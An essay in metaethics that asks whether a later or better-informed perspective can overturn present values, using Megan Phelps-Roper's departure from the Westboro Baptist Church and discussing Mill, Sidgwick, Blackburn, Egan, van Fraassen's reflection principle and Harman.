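# Idealised reflection and whether a later or better-informed perspective can overturn present values

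## The argument from changed minds to idealised values

People revise what they value, and they often judge the later view to be better. Some philosophers have built a theory of value on this. They hold that what is good for a person is what she would care about after ideal reflection, for example if she knew the relevant facts and imagined them vividly. On this theory, her present wishes are only a guess at her values and can be wrong. The theory belongs to metaethics, the study of what value is and how anyone could know it.

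Megan Phelps-Roper described her change of mind to journalists in unusual detail. She grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, a congregation of fewer than a hundred people that her grandfather founded in Topeka, Kansas. The church became notorious for picketing the funerals of soldiers and of gay men who had died of AIDS. Its members saw disasters as God's judgments and celebrated them. *Unfollow*, a *New Yorker* profile (Chen 2015), traces how she stopped celebrating. When the actress Brittany Murphy died in December 2009, Phelps-Roper felt a pang that nobody around her seemed to share, and she concluded that something was wrong with her. In July 2011 she wept at a photograph of a starving child in Somalia while her mother wrote a post thanking God for the famine. This time she wondered whether something was wrong with the church. She left in November 2012.

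She changed in several different ways over those years. Her taste in music shifted after C.G., a stranger on Twitter, introduced her to indie bands, but nobody would say that her earlier taste had been a mistake. She also stopped believing the church's prediction that its members would soon flee to Israel to await the end of the world, which she had taken seriously enough to start learning Hebrew. Dropping a false prediction changes what is worth preparing for, but it need not change what a person cares about. She also came to think that she had been wrong to rejoice at deaths, even at the time, and she set out to make amends. She *reappraised* the rejoicing, meaning that she judged it again from another perspective. If the later judgement has authority over the earlier one, so that the rejoicing was a mistake and not merely a different taste, then the later judgement *overturned* the earlier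 one.

A sceptic might attribute this last change to a correction of facts too, but that explanation seems to fit the picketing better than the rejoicing. In Michigan Public's *How Twitter Helped Change The Mind Of A Westboro Baptist Church Member* (2019), Phelps-Roper explained that the members had thought of a funeral picket as "a loving thing", a warning to people on their way to hell. Without the belief in hell, the picket loses its point, but the concern for one's neighbour remains. Her discomfort with the rejoicing, however, came in 2009 and 2011, and she didn't think that the church might be wrong about everything until July 2012. In between, she was searching the Bible for passages in which prophets weep over disaster. So her evaluation seems to have changed while she still accepted most of the doctrine. The evidence is her own recollection, though, given after she knew the outcome,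 and people in that position tend to find early signs of what they later became.

Steve Drain came to Topeka in 2000 to film a sceptical documentary about the church, but its message convinced him and he joined the next year. Like Phelps-Roper, he had seen the church from both outside and inside, but he ended up with the beliefs she had started with. Each of them could call their later view an improvement. If only one of them is right, a later view cannot get its authority just from the person having changed their mind and approving of the change.

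### Evaluations, idealised selves and two views of value

An *evaluation* here is any attitude that counts something as good, bad or worth pursuing. Phelps-Roper's delight at a death and her commitment to obey God were evaluations, but her expectation of the end of the world was not. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, uses a similarly broad category, ranging from desires and unreflective feelings of approval to considered judgements about what one ought to do.

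An *idealisation* is a specified change to a person, after which one consults her evaluations. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of pineapple, which he has no desire to eat but would love if he tried it. The idealisation is acquaintance with the taste, and Sobel with that acquaintance is his *idealised self*. Philosophers call the idealised self an *ideal adviser* when they ask what that self would want the actual, less well-informed person to do. A nineteen-year-old Phelps-Roper who fully understood what a picket does to a bereaved family might have advised the actual one to stay at home.

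*Idealising subjectivism* is the view that something is valuable for a person because her idealised self would value it. On this view, the pineapple is good for Sobel because he would want it if he knew what it was like. As Sobel stresses, subjectivists claim that desires of the right sort make a thing good for a person, not merely that they accompany her good or reliably indicate it.

*Realism about value* denies this. Street defines it as the claim that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. A realist thinks, for example, that cruelty to the bereaved is bad even if everyone, after any amount of reflection, would approve of it. Street clarifies this independence with the judgement that Hitler was morally depraved. Everyone agrees that its truth depends on what Hitler valued, since he would not have been depraved had he valued peace and human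 rights. Realists hold that, given what he did value, the judgement is true whatever stance he or anyone else takes towards it, "now or upon reflection". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* describes a looser common ground, on which realists need only hold that moral claims aim to report facts and that some are true; only some accounts add independence from human thought. An idealising subjectivist could be a realist in that looser sense. Here the word always includes independence from our evaluative attitudes.

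The two views disagree about whether a verdict *tracks* value or *constitutes* it. A verdict tracks value if it detects a fact that holds independently of the verdict, and constitutes value if the fact holds because of the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is made of carbon and is worth something. A laboratory test tracks the carbon, which was there before anyone tested. What buyers will pay constitutes the price, so there would be no price if nobody wanted diamonds.

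### The five steps

The argument that leads from changed minds to idealising subjectivism runs as follows.

1. Any present evaluation could be reappraised.
2. Some perspectives from which a person would reappraise it are better than her present one.
3. The verdict of a better perspective overrides the present verdict.
4. There is a best perspective, or a set of best ones that agree.
5. So a person's values are what she would endorse from there.

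Phelps-Roper's story makes the early steps appealing. Strangers on Twitter kept finding contradictions in the church's theology, and she told Michigan Public that she came away thinking "we could be wrong about something". Step 1 extends that thought to everything anyone values, so her present tolerance is as open to re-examination as her former zeal was.

The methods her critics used to improve her perspective bear on step 2. David Abitbol, a Jewish blogger living in Jerusalem, challenged her consistency. One of the church's signs demanded the death penalty for gay people. Yet her own mother had once committed a sexual sin that, as Abitbol pointed out, Leviticus also makes a capital crime, and the church accepted that she had repented, which she could not have done if she had been executed. C.G. appealed to imagination instead, and asked her to think of the families who had to watch hers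 rejoicing. Consistency and vivid imagination are both standard ingredients of the idealisations that philosophers propose, and in her case they happened to support the same change. But consistency alone would also have let her remove the double standard by condemning her mother.

Step 3 gives authority to the better perspective, but it doesn't help her work out which perspective is better. The conflict between her pang and the church's glee was much the same in 2009 and in 2011. In 2009 she ranked the church's perspective above her own and treated the pang as the error. By 2011 she was beginning to reverse that ranking.

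A realist can accept all of this. On her view, a perspective is better when it is better at detecting what is valuable, so it overrides a worse one. A jeweller with a magnifying glass overrules a customer on whether a stone is a diamond, but the jeweller's opinion doesn't make it one. The realist could also grant step 4 and say that the best perspectives agree because they all have the same facts in view. It would then be true that whatever is valuable for a person is also what that person would endorse from the best perspective. The realist would still reject step 5 as a subjectivist means it. The match between value and ideal endorsement doesn't settle which explains the other, and on the realist's account the person would endorse the thing because it is valuable.

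It would be hasty, however, to count the experience of having been wrong as evidence for realism, because anti-realists can also call a present judgement mistaken, as Street makes clear. Her example is the view that a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has it would survive in *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which she has adjusted her particular judgements and general principles until they fit one another. Someone who holds this view can say that Phelps-Roper had a reason to stay away from the funerals even when she sincerely thought she had none. Her judgement was mistaken because it differed from the one she would have reached on reflection. The view rules out only truths about value that are independent of everything she and others would judge on reflection.

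The subjectivist needs step 4 far more than the realist does. Steps 2 and 3 imply that some perspective is better than the present one and that its verdict overrides the present verdict, but they don't imply that there is a best perspective. There is no largest whole number, for example, even though every whole number has a larger one above it. An endless series of better perspectives might do no harm if the verdicts stayed the same from some point upwards, because one could then treat the settled verdict as the best one. But if the verdicts keep alternating between approval and rejection, every verdict is overridden by a later one, and none is left to determine what the person's values are.

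The other way for step 4 to fail is a tie. Suppose two perspectives, one reached mainly through argument and the other mainly through experience, are both unsurpassed but disagree about whether a life of obedience is worth living. The realist can say that at least one of them is mistaken, even if nobody can tell which. The subjectivist can't appeal to a fact behind the verdicts, because on her view the verdicts make the facts. She could count as a person's values only what all the best perspectives endorse, and accept that many questions about what is good for that person have no answer. Or she could say that the person has one set of values relative to each perspective, but then step 5 no longer identifies a single set as the person's values. Neither position is absurd, but both establish less than the argument seemed to.

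Even if step 4 succeeds, the subjectivist still has to justify preferring idealised responses to actual ones. The philosopher David Enoch has put this challenge to philosophers who hold that our responses constitute value. As *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes, they rarely hold that all our actual responses do so.

### Mill's judges and Sidgwick's forecast

John Stuart Mill used the idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861), before it had its current name, to explain how some pleasures could be better than others in kind and not only in amount. If "all or almost all who have experience of both" pleasures clearly prefer one, and not out of a sense of duty, Mill counts it as the more desirable. If they would keep it even if it brought more discontent, and would not trade it for any quantity of the other, he counts it as superior in quality. If a fool or a pig disagrees, he says, it is because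 they know only their own side of the question. For Mill, the judgement of those who know both is final, and where they differ, the majority decides.

Mill's test lets a better perspective override a worse one, and when the best perspectives disagree, the majority decides. He offers little reason to think that the outvoted judges are wrong, beyond saying that there is no other tribunal. Some people also know the higher pleasures and still drift into indolence. Mill replies that they did not choose the lower pleasures over the higher ones, but had already lost the capacity for the higher ones. That may often be true, but the reply is risky because it lets anyone dismiss a judge who gives an unwelcome verdict. Westboro could say that Phelps-Roper had lost her feeling for the truth, and she could say that Drain had lost his feeling for other people. It is also unclear whether the judges' preferences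 are evidence that one pleasure is better than another or are what makes it better. Mill asks what means there are of "determining" which of two pains is the more acute, which sounds like a question about evidence, but Sobel still counts him as an inspiration for the subjectivist project.

Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, came closer to a definition by repairing a simpler one. Hobbes had said that a man calls good whatever he desires. Sidgwick objected that people desire champagne they know will disagree with them, and are often disappointed when they get what they desire, so desire alone identifies only apparent good. He then tried replacing the desired with the desirable, meaning what a person would desire if he thought it within his power and had a perfect forecast, "emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. This forecast still leaves out the consequences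 of having it.

Sidgwick defines a man's future good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if, at the present time, he accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realised them in imagination. Sidgwick doesn't rely on later regret because some conduct does its worst damage by changing what people want. A man may live and die "the life of a contented pig" and regret nothing, and this may only show that his standards have sunk. Under Sidgwick's definition, the man compares that life with the better one he might have led while neither has yet changed him.

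Sidgwick saw the appeal of this definition. It contains an ideal, but he thought the ideal could be spelled out entirely in terms of actual or hypothetical facts, without any further judgement of value. Still, it seemed to him closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's good on the whole has authority over the desires that conflict with it, and he went on to define a person's ultimate good as what she would desire if her desires were "in harmony with reason". That phrase raises a question the factual definition had avoided, which is what reason requires of a desire. Later writers such as Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith developed their own versions of the idealised standpoint. Some of them extended it from a person's own good, which Sidgwick was defining, to her reasons for acting in general. That extension is necessary for Phelps-Roper's case,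 because she came to regret mainly what she had done to other people.

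## Whether every evaluation is open to reappraisal

Step 1 of the argument is that a person could reappraise any evaluation she now has. Taken literally, that is a modest claim, because she may reappraise an evaluation and keep it. The argument for idealised values needs a stronger claim, because a better perspective could never overturn an evaluation that was certain to survive every reappraisal. The claim to test is therefore that any of her evaluations, including the ones she is surest of, could turn out to be mistaken.

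### Past errors and how far they generalise

The most familiar reason for believing that every evaluation is open to reappraisal is that people have been confidently wrong before. Slavery, judicial torture and the subjection of wives to their husbands all had sincere and thoughtful defenders. Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, admits that he seldom wonders whether wanton cruelty might be acceptable after all, but adds that history is full of people who were just as sure as he is, and of moral beliefs he is sure are false. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, infers that since our moral judgements have gone wrong in the past, we have no reason to suspect that we now have everything right.

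This induction makes it likely that some present evaluations are mistaken, but it doesn't show that every one of them could be. A proofreader who has found misprints in every earlier edition of a dictionary should expect some in the new one, but she needn't suspect the entry for "cat". People also seem to have been badly wrong much more often about whose suffering counts and which punishments are deserved than about whether suffering matters at all. So the record gives stronger grounds for doubting some kinds of evaluation than others.

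The induction also relies on present evaluations, because counting the defence of slavery as a past error requires trusting the judgement that slavery is wrong. If all of today's evaluations were suspect, the list of past errors would be too, and the induction would lose its premise. Gamester (2021) points out in *Fallibility without Facts* that a person can still coherently think that some of her evaluations are wrong without knowing which, although she can't call a particular judgement mistaken while making it.

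Calling a past change the correction of an error takes a further judgement. In *Progressive Valuation*, a draft book chapter, Kitcher offers a test that doesn't appeal to an independent realm of values. He sees progress in valuing as overcoming deficiencies in people's judgements about what to pursue and how to live. A change is progressive if people were justified in making it and it stays justified as they go on revising their practices. It must also affect their conduct. Later generations can lose what earlier ones gained. On this test, Phelps-Roper's departure from Westboro and Drain's arrival could not both be progress, but only continued scrutiny could show which was. Kitcher also warns against reading a change of values into every change of choice. Germans who traded family heirlooms for food during the Weimar inflation still prized the heirlooms, but they were hungry, and a person's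 priorities among her desires can depend on which other desires are pressing.

### A web of values

Another argument for step 1 starts from how values are connected. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared knowledge to a ship whose sailors have to rebuild it on the open sea, replacing some planks while standing on others. W. V. Quine, who made the image famous, argued in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that no statement is immune to revision. When experience conflicts with a person's beliefs, she can resolve the conflict by changing any of them, even a law of logic, if she makes enough adjustments elsewhere. If values are connected in a similar way, a person can criticise any of them by appeal to the rest. The comparison is imperfect, because in Quine's account experience puts pressure on beliefs from outside, and it is less clear what does so for values. Feelings such as Phelps-Roper's pang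 at a stranger's death may do so.

Suppose that a woman called Ines has just three values, honesty, kindness and loyalty. She can criticise each by appeal to the other two:

- *Honesty.* She says whatever she thinks. This hurts people, which is unkind, and it gives away her friends' secrets, which is disloyal. She could settle for not lying, and allow herself to keep quiet.
- *Kindness.* She comforts people with flattery, which is dishonest, and she flatters her friends' enemies too, which is disloyal. She could confine her comfort to what is true and costs her friends nothing.
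- *Loyalty.* She covers for a friend who bullies his staff. She has to lie for him, and his victims go on suffering. She could stand by her friends without helping them do wrong.

So for each of Ines's values, there is a standpoint from which she could revise it, but it doesn't follow that there is one from which she could revise them all at once. Logicians call this mistaken inference a quantifier shift, because it swaps the order of "for each" and "there is". On a ward with three night nurses, any one of them can take a break while the other two watch the patients, but they can't all take it together. Likewise, Ines needs kindness and loyalty to find fault with her honesty. If she suspends all three, she can still notice facts and contradictions, but she has no standard for judging any change as better or worse.

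Ines could, however, replace all three values in turn. She revises her honesty in the light of her kindness and loyalty, then her kindness in the light of her loyalty and new honesty, and finally her loyalty in the light of the two new values. By the end none of the original values is left, although she relied on two values at every step. Whether the whole series is an improvement depends on which standards are used to judge it. Ridge (2015), in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, distinguishes the standards a person has now, those she has at each stage, and those she will have at the end. Ines approves of each change when she makes it, but her original self might be appalled by the result. Her final approval is little evidence of improvement, since most people approve of the standards they currently have.

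The shift is logically invalid, but other premises could still support its conclusion. Lenman describes an "optimistic rationalist", who thinks that the facts, together with norms of rationality thin enough to bind any rational creature, would settle every moral disagreement. If that were so, Ines could doubt all her values at once and use reason alone to decide which to keep. Lenman assumes that it isn't so. She could also doubt them all at once if, as some realists think, people can intuit independent facts about value, because she could then judge her values by those facts. Without some such basis, she can doubt each of her values at some point in her life, but never all of them at once. Doubting them separately is enough for step 1, which concerns evaluations one at a time, but it doesn't support the picture of an ideal judge who has set aside every value and then chooses among them.

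### "I might be wrong"

The remaining argument comes from how people qualify their judgements. A passenger checking the road for a driver may say that she thinks no cars are coming but might be mistaken, and nobody finds this contradictory. People say the same about moral questions. If anyone can add "I might be wrong" to any sincere judgement of value, no evaluation is beyond doubt.

The passenger's remark is easy to explain, because the road may not be as she believes. A value judgement is harder to explain if it is more like a desire than a belief. In Bex-Priestley's example, someone who wants the cat to be on the mat when it is elsewhere has an unsatisfied desire, but she needn't have made a mistake. This is a problem for *expressivists*, who hold that calling stealing wrong expresses something like disapproval rather than describing a fact. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist, wants to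 show that expressivists can keep talking about moral truth and error as everyone else does, a project he calls *quasi-realism*.

Blackburn gave an account of moral doubt in *Ruling Passions* (1998). He admires traits such as being well informed, sensitive, imaginative and coherent, and he sees that people who lack them form bad opinions as a result. It would be "unpardonably smug" to think himself exempt. So when he worries that one of his views is mistaken, he worries that some improvement in these respects would lead him to give it up. C.G.'s appeal to Phelps-Roper's imagination could have led her to worry about her rejoicing in this way.

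Blackburn offers this as an account of doubting one's own view and declines to say what makes a view mistaken. Idealising subjectivists go further and hold that the improved verdict constitutes a person's values. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post written after a talk by the philosopher Andy Egan, presents fallibility as the main reason to idealise. If a thing were wrong for someone just because she disapproved of it, she could never be mistaken and could learn nothing from reflection. Defining wrongness by what her idealised self would disapprove of allows for both error and learning.

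### Egan's objection

In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* (2007), Egan argues that Blackburn's account doesn't let a person suspect herself of one kind of mistake. Egan calls a belief *stable* if the believer would keep it through any change she would endorse as an improvement. Suppose that Phelps-Roper is an expressivist of Blackburn's kind. From her point of view, the objection runs as follows.

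1. If one of my moral views is mistaken, some improvement to my outlook would remove it.
2. If the view is stable, no improvement would remove it.
3. So none of my stable views is mistaken.
4. Other people's stable views can be mistaken.
5. So I have a guarantee, in advance of any inquiry, against an error that other people can make.

Philosophers often support the fourth claim by imagining a perfectly coherent Caligula who aims only to maximise suffering and would not regard any change of mind as an improvement. The rest of us can say that he is wrong, because we don't share his standards of improvement. A more realistic case would be a Westboro member who would still delight in disasters after every change he was willing to call an improvement. Phelps-Roper could call his view stable and mistaken, but she couldn't coherently suspect the same of her own. If he accepted Blackburn's account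 too, he would claim the same guarantee against her, which is the smugness that Blackburn set out to avoid.

Blackburn replied in *Truth and a Priori Possibility* (2009) that Egan had confused two claims. Blackburn accepts that a view is true if no real improvement would undermine it, but denies that it is true whenever nothing its holder would *recognise* as an improvement would undermine it. Stability guarantees only the second condition, so a stable view may be false, because a real improvement that its holder would never accept as one might undermine it. In the list above, the list's first claim uses "improvement" to mean a real improvement, but its second claim follows from the definition of stability only if the word means a change that the holder would endorse.

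The distinction is sound, and it is easy to apply to other people. An outsider can say that sympathy for mourners would improve a Westboro member's outlook even if he would regard it as a temptation. It is harder for an expressivist to say what she is thinking when she applies the distinction to herself, since she calls changes improvements when she approves of them. Sebastian Köhler objected in 2015 that Blackburn had not identified any coherent state of mind that the sentence "I might be stably mistaken" could express. A realist doesn't have this difficulty, because she can think that there may be facts about value she would never come to accept.

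Ridge tried to supply the missing state of mind by distinguishing what *would* happen from what *could* happen. He is confident that his pen would fall if he dropped it, but he doesn't completely rule out that it could float. In the same way, he says, a person can think that her view would survive every improvement and still admit that one could overturn it. If she is certain that no improvement could overturn it, she is smug, but the fault lies in her certainty and not in expressivism.

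Ridge's explanation doesn't seem to be enough. As Gamester objects, the pen would fall and could fail to fall, but it couldn't both fall and fail to fall. Ridge has explained how a person who believes that her view is stable can still allow that it might be mistaken, because it might not be stable after all. But Egan asked how she can suspect that her view is both stable and mistaken, and Ridge hasn't explained that. Bex-Priestley makes a similar point without assuming that she is certain of anything. Even an expressivist who has no idea which of her views are stable is committed to thinking that if a given view of hers is stable, it is true, and no realist would accept that.

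Bex-Priestley accepts the guarantee and denies that it does any harm. He can doubt every one of his moral judgements, but he can't coherently believe that his false ones are incapable of correction. He has to find out by observation whether other people can correct theirs, and he reports that he has never met anyone he considered hopeless. He counts the guarantee as an advantage because it removes the sceptical fear that the best possible reflection might lead everyone astray. A realist may reply that the theory has only made that fear impossible to express.

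Gamester tries to remove the asymmetry. Roughly, he counts a judgement as determinately correct only if self-improvement from every reasonable starting point would favour it. The reasonable starting points are those that a person's own inquiry would lead her to accept as reasonable. If two reasonable people would improve their way to opposite verdicts, the question has no determinate answer, and neither of them is privileged. This risks leaving too many questions without a determinate answer. Gamester doubts that the permissibility of eating meat is one of them, because he suspects that those who think it permissible lack some information, sensitivity or coherence that they could acquire, but they could suspect the same of him.

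Idealising subjectivism avoids the smugness more simply. If Phelps-Roper's idealised self fixes what is valuable for her, and the Westboro member's idealised self fixes what is valuable for him, then neither has a guarantee that the other lacks. But each idealised self is then infallible about its owner's values, so the appeal to "I might be wrong" creates a difficulty for the argument it was meant to support. The appeal makes step 1 plausible by letting a person doubt whatever she now values. If she also doubts what she would value after ideal reflection, the subjectivist has to tell her that this further doubt makes no sense, whereas a realist can allow it.

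### Candidates for immunity

Some evaluations seem safe from reappraisal, and the best candidate may be the judgment that one's own agony is bad. In the discussion under *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics*, the blogger maintains that suffering is self-evidently bad, just as it is self-evident that one may infer "q" from "p" and "if p then q". It is hard to see how a person in agony could find that it wasn't bad in itself, even if she judged it worth enduring, for instance to save a limb.

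Yet people have denied something close to the claim that agony is bad for the person who feels it. The Stoics taught that pain is not strictly an evil, because only vice is. Neurologists have also described patients who, after brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't mind it. If we reply that a sensation nobody minds isn't agony, we make the sufferer's rejection of what she feels part of the meaning of "agony", and the claim that agony is bad for her then has much less content than it seemed to. Ridge holds a similar belief, that pleasure is sometimes good as an end. He allows that even if he can't imagine any evidence against it, this could be a failure of his imagination. The same caution seems right for agony. A person can re-examine the judgement that her agony is bad even if she has no serious reason to expect it to fail.

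The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a different kind of fixed point, which he called *volitional necessity*. People care about some things so deeply that they can't bring themselves to act against them, and they don't want to be able to. His best-known illustration is Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other." In another example, a mother concludes after careful thought that it would be best to give up her child for adoption, then finds that she can't do it, even though she still thinks it would be best.

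Her case doesn't refute step 1, because she has reappraised her attachment and, at least in part, judged against it, even though she can't give it up. But it raises a problem for idealisation. Frankfurt thought that such necessities help to make a person who she is. If the mother's idealised self no longer had the attachment, it would be doubtful whether that self was still her. Yet if every idealisation has to preserve the attachment, the attachment will shape her idealised self's verdicts, however badly it fares when she examines it.

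The norms of reflection, such as consistency and attention to evidence, are a third candidate, because criticising any of them requires using some of the others. Gamester describes two ways they might be arranged. In a hierarchy, each norm is assessed against a higher one, and unless the series is endless, it stops at norms that cannot be assessed against any other. In a footnote he mentions a possible argument that the highest norms must be right because nobody can escape them. He prefers the model of Neurath's boat, in which every norm of inquiry is assessed against others. Kitcher similarly holds that people learn from their successes and failures how to judge values, then use the improved methods to reconsider what they had counted as success.

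Particular norms of reflection do seem open to revision in this way. Phelps-Roper was moved by David Abitbol's charge that Westboro applied Leviticus inconsistently, but another person might reasonably decide to live with a conflict between two convictions until she understood it better. She would be relaxing the demand for consistency for the sake of caution, though she couldn't abandon it altogether on such grounds. If she no longer minded contradictions at all, finding that consistency conflicted with caution would give her no reason to give up either. So the norms of reflection, like Ines's values, can be criticised separately, but nobody could use reflection to reject them all together. This doesn't prove that the norms are correct, only that reflection depends on them.

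### What follows from being revisable

None of these candidates clearly defeats step 1 if it claims only that a person could re-examine each of her evaluations, one at a time, and conceivably find it mistaken. That claim gives her no reason to revise any of them. Ridge can't quite rule out that a pen will float, but he still relies on gravity. Allan Gibbard, whom Lenman quotes, notes that a person whom nobody could persuade would be hard to live with, but that one who gave way to every demand would be open to manipulation. A person who dropped her evaluations merely because she could conceivably find them mistaken would also be open to manipulation. She needs a specific reason to doubt an evaluation, such as a fact she had overlooked or a conflict with something else she values.

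The possibility of revision is also not evidence that a better perspective exists. Someone who already holds the best view can still change it, but only for the worse. Drain revised his scepticism about Westboro by joining the church. Gamester describes a case in which self-improvement could lead a person to settle permanently on a judgement or, just as easily, on its opposite. He says she might as well flip a coin to answer the question. Her present judgement would be fully open to revision, but she couldn't infer from this which answer was better.

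## When a later self's verdict should count now

Steps 2 and 3 of the argument require a perspective that is better than a person's present one and has authority over it. Her later perspective is the obvious candidate, because she will probably know more by then and can sometimes predict now what she will think. It is easiest to work out when to defer to a later self in the case of beliefs, because it is fairly clear what makes one position better than another.

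### Deferring to a later belief

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle*. For any claim A and any number r from 0 to 1:

P_now(A given that P_later(A) = r) = r

Here P(A) is a person's confidence in A, expressed as a probability. On the supposition that she will later be 80 per cent confident of A, she should be 80 per cent confident of it now. It follows that her present confidence should equal the average of the levels she might reach later, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose a patient thinks a test has a one in four chance of leaving her 90 per cent confident that she has a disease, and a three in four chance of leaving her 10 per cent confident. Her confidence now should be (0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.1) = 0.3, or 30 per cent. If she were certain that the test would leave her 90 per cent confident, she should be 90 per cent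 confident already.

Van Fraassen supported the principle with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that she will later be 90 per cent confident of A. Supposing that this will happen, she is now only 50 per cent confident of A. She sells a bookmaker a ticket for 50 cents that pays a dollar if A is true, and the sale is cancelled if her confidence never reaches 90 per cent. If it does reach 90 per cent, she will think 90 cents a fair price for the ticket and buy it back, losing 40 cents whether or not A is true. The bookmaker also bets her 20 cents, at even odds, that her confidence won't reach 90 per cent, so she loses 20 cents overall whether it does or not.

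The principle still gives some absurd advice. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples into six types. In David Christensen's example, a drug makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. By the reflection principle, someone who is sure she will take the drug should already be 99 per cent confident that she will be able to fly. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, gives a more ordinary case, a person who becomes sure after ten drinks that he can drive safely. William Talbott's example involves lost evidence. A woman eating spaghetti knows that she will forget this dinner but remember that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Her later confidence that she ate it tonight will be 10 per cent, but that is no reason to doubt it while she is looking at her plate. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that his critics' examples mostly resembled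 the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would rob him of his judgement. *Diachronic Dutch Books* accepts that such cases defeat the principle, although many of Briggs's versions need adjusting first.

Briggs restricts the principle to a person who is certain that she will respond to whatever she learns as she now thinks she should, and that whatever she comes to accept as evidence will be true. Forgetting the spaghetti violates the first requirement. The drug may violate either, depending on whether it makes her misjudge her evidence or gives her false evidence, such as a voice from the clouds telling her that she can fly.

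Hardly anyone is certain of either thing, so Briggs adds a version for people with doubts. On the supposition that she will later have confidence r in a claim, a person should now have confidence r minus the amount by which she expects r to exceed what her evidence supports. In an example from Maher, she is 90 per cent sure that her friend Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and if he doesn't know, he is guessing. He is so persuasive that she will be certain of whatever he tells her. A report of heads has a 95 per cent chance of being right, because Persi knows the outcome 90 per cent of the time and guesses correctly another 5 per cent. So on the supposition that she will become certain of heads, she should now be 95 per cent confident of it.

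A bookmaker can still take money from a person who distrusts her later self, but Briggs argues that her loss shows self-doubt, not inconsistency. For example, someone who expects to be drunk tonight and decides in advance to give tonight's opinions less weight has consistent beliefs.

Briggs's counterexample comes closest to the case of values. An agnostic is thinking of doing a doctorate at a university whose professors hold unusual views about when one may believe something. She expects that going would make her 90 per cent confident that God exists. She should defer to the person she would become there if she thinks the place would teach her to notice a kind of evidence she now misses, but not if she thinks it would ruin her standards. The restricted principle can't settle which description is right, because it relies on her present opinion of what the evidence would support. She can defer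 to a later self who knows more, provided that self reasons in a way she already accepts.

### What could replace new evidence

Some changes in what people want come from ordinary new evidence. If Sobel can predict that he would want pineapple once he had tasted it, he has good reason to try some now, because he already likes pleasant food and would learn that pineapple is pleasant. Sidgwick's perfect forecast works in the same way on a larger scale. The harder case is a change in what a person cares about, such as Phelps-Roper's revulsion at celebrating deaths while she still accepted most of the doctrine.

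A process that a person trusts before she knows where it will lead can substitute for new evidence. If she believes that vividly imagining other people's lives makes her a better judge of how to treat them, she has some reason to defer to whatever she would conclude after imagining them, much as a patient trusts a test before she sees the result. This applies Briggs's requirement that the later self respond to things as the present self thinks she should.

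The requirement that the evidence be true is harder to apply to feelings. A realist can say that the new feeling must be accurate, and that people sometimes detect something bad by feeling pity. A subjectivist has no independent fact for the feeling to match, so she can judge it only by the quality of the process that produced it. A later self can also lose a feeling, much as it can forget evidence. A surgeon who no longer minds the sight of blood has probably overcome a useless squeamishness. If he no longer minds his patients' fear either, he has lost something that his younger self could feel, and his calm is a poor guide to how much their fear matters.

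### "I'll be glad I did it"

A later self may not deserve deference even if nothing is wrong with her judgement. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) starts with a choice between going to a film and working on her paper. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should work. By being glad, she means preferring what happened to what would otherwise have happened, not feeling happy.

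The principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires seems to support this inference. According to this principle, a person should prefer an outcome now if she reasonably expects that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be no worse placed to judge facts or values.

Harman's main counterexample is a fourteen-year-old girl who has decided to conceive a child. She knows that motherhood will be easier when she is older, and that a child now would make a good education much harder to get. She also knows that she would love the child and wouldn't wish she had waited. Reflection for Desires implies that she should already prefer to conceive now, yet it seems clear that she should wait.

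Harman denies that love would distort the mother's later judgement. The mother can admit that waiting would have been better overall and still reasonably prefer that her child exist, because she loves that particular person. At fourteen she doesn't love this person yet, so nothing supports the preference, even if she can predict that she will have a good ground for it later.

In another case, parents must decide whether their deaf baby, Stevie, should have a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear and learn to speak. Without it, he would probably grow up to be a happy deaf man, with friendships and strengths shaped by his deafness. His parents would love that man and wouldn't wish he had turned out so differently. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because in her view deafness closes off more than deaf culture gives. Many deaf people reject that view, and she grants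 it is controversial. But to refute Reflection for Desires, she needs only the weaker claim that the parents aren't required to prefer leaving Stevie deaf.

Harman also makes a stronger claim about reasonable preferences in Stevie's case. If the girl had waited, she would have had a different child, so her later preference at least favours what is better for the child she has. But Stevie would exist either way, so if Harman is right about deafness, his parents would come to prefer an outcome that was worse for him and for them. She thinks even this preference would be reasonable. A reader who doubts that can still accept what she says about the girl.

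A quicker diagnosis is that the girl would be glad whichever way she chose, so the same reasoning supports opposite conclusions. If she waits and has a son called Tommy in her twenties, she will be glad that she waited. Harman agrees that something must have gone wrong, but says that this doesn't explain what. Someone could still conclude that both choices are reasonable, even though conceiving at fourteen is not. Comparing degrees of gladness doesn't help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. Mary would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of having stopped at four, because love produces stronger feelings than prudence does.

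Harman explains the contrast with belief by saying that beliefs aim at the truth, and the truth about how a coin landed doesn't change overnight. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change even if nobody learns anything. Derek Parfit described a patient who on Thursday would choose a fairly painful operation on Sunday over a much worse one on Saturday. On Sunday morning he wakes up unable to remember whether he has had the Saturday operation, and he hopes he has, because then the pain would be over. Harman thinks this hope may be reasonable and still give the patient no reason on Thursday to choose the worse operation.

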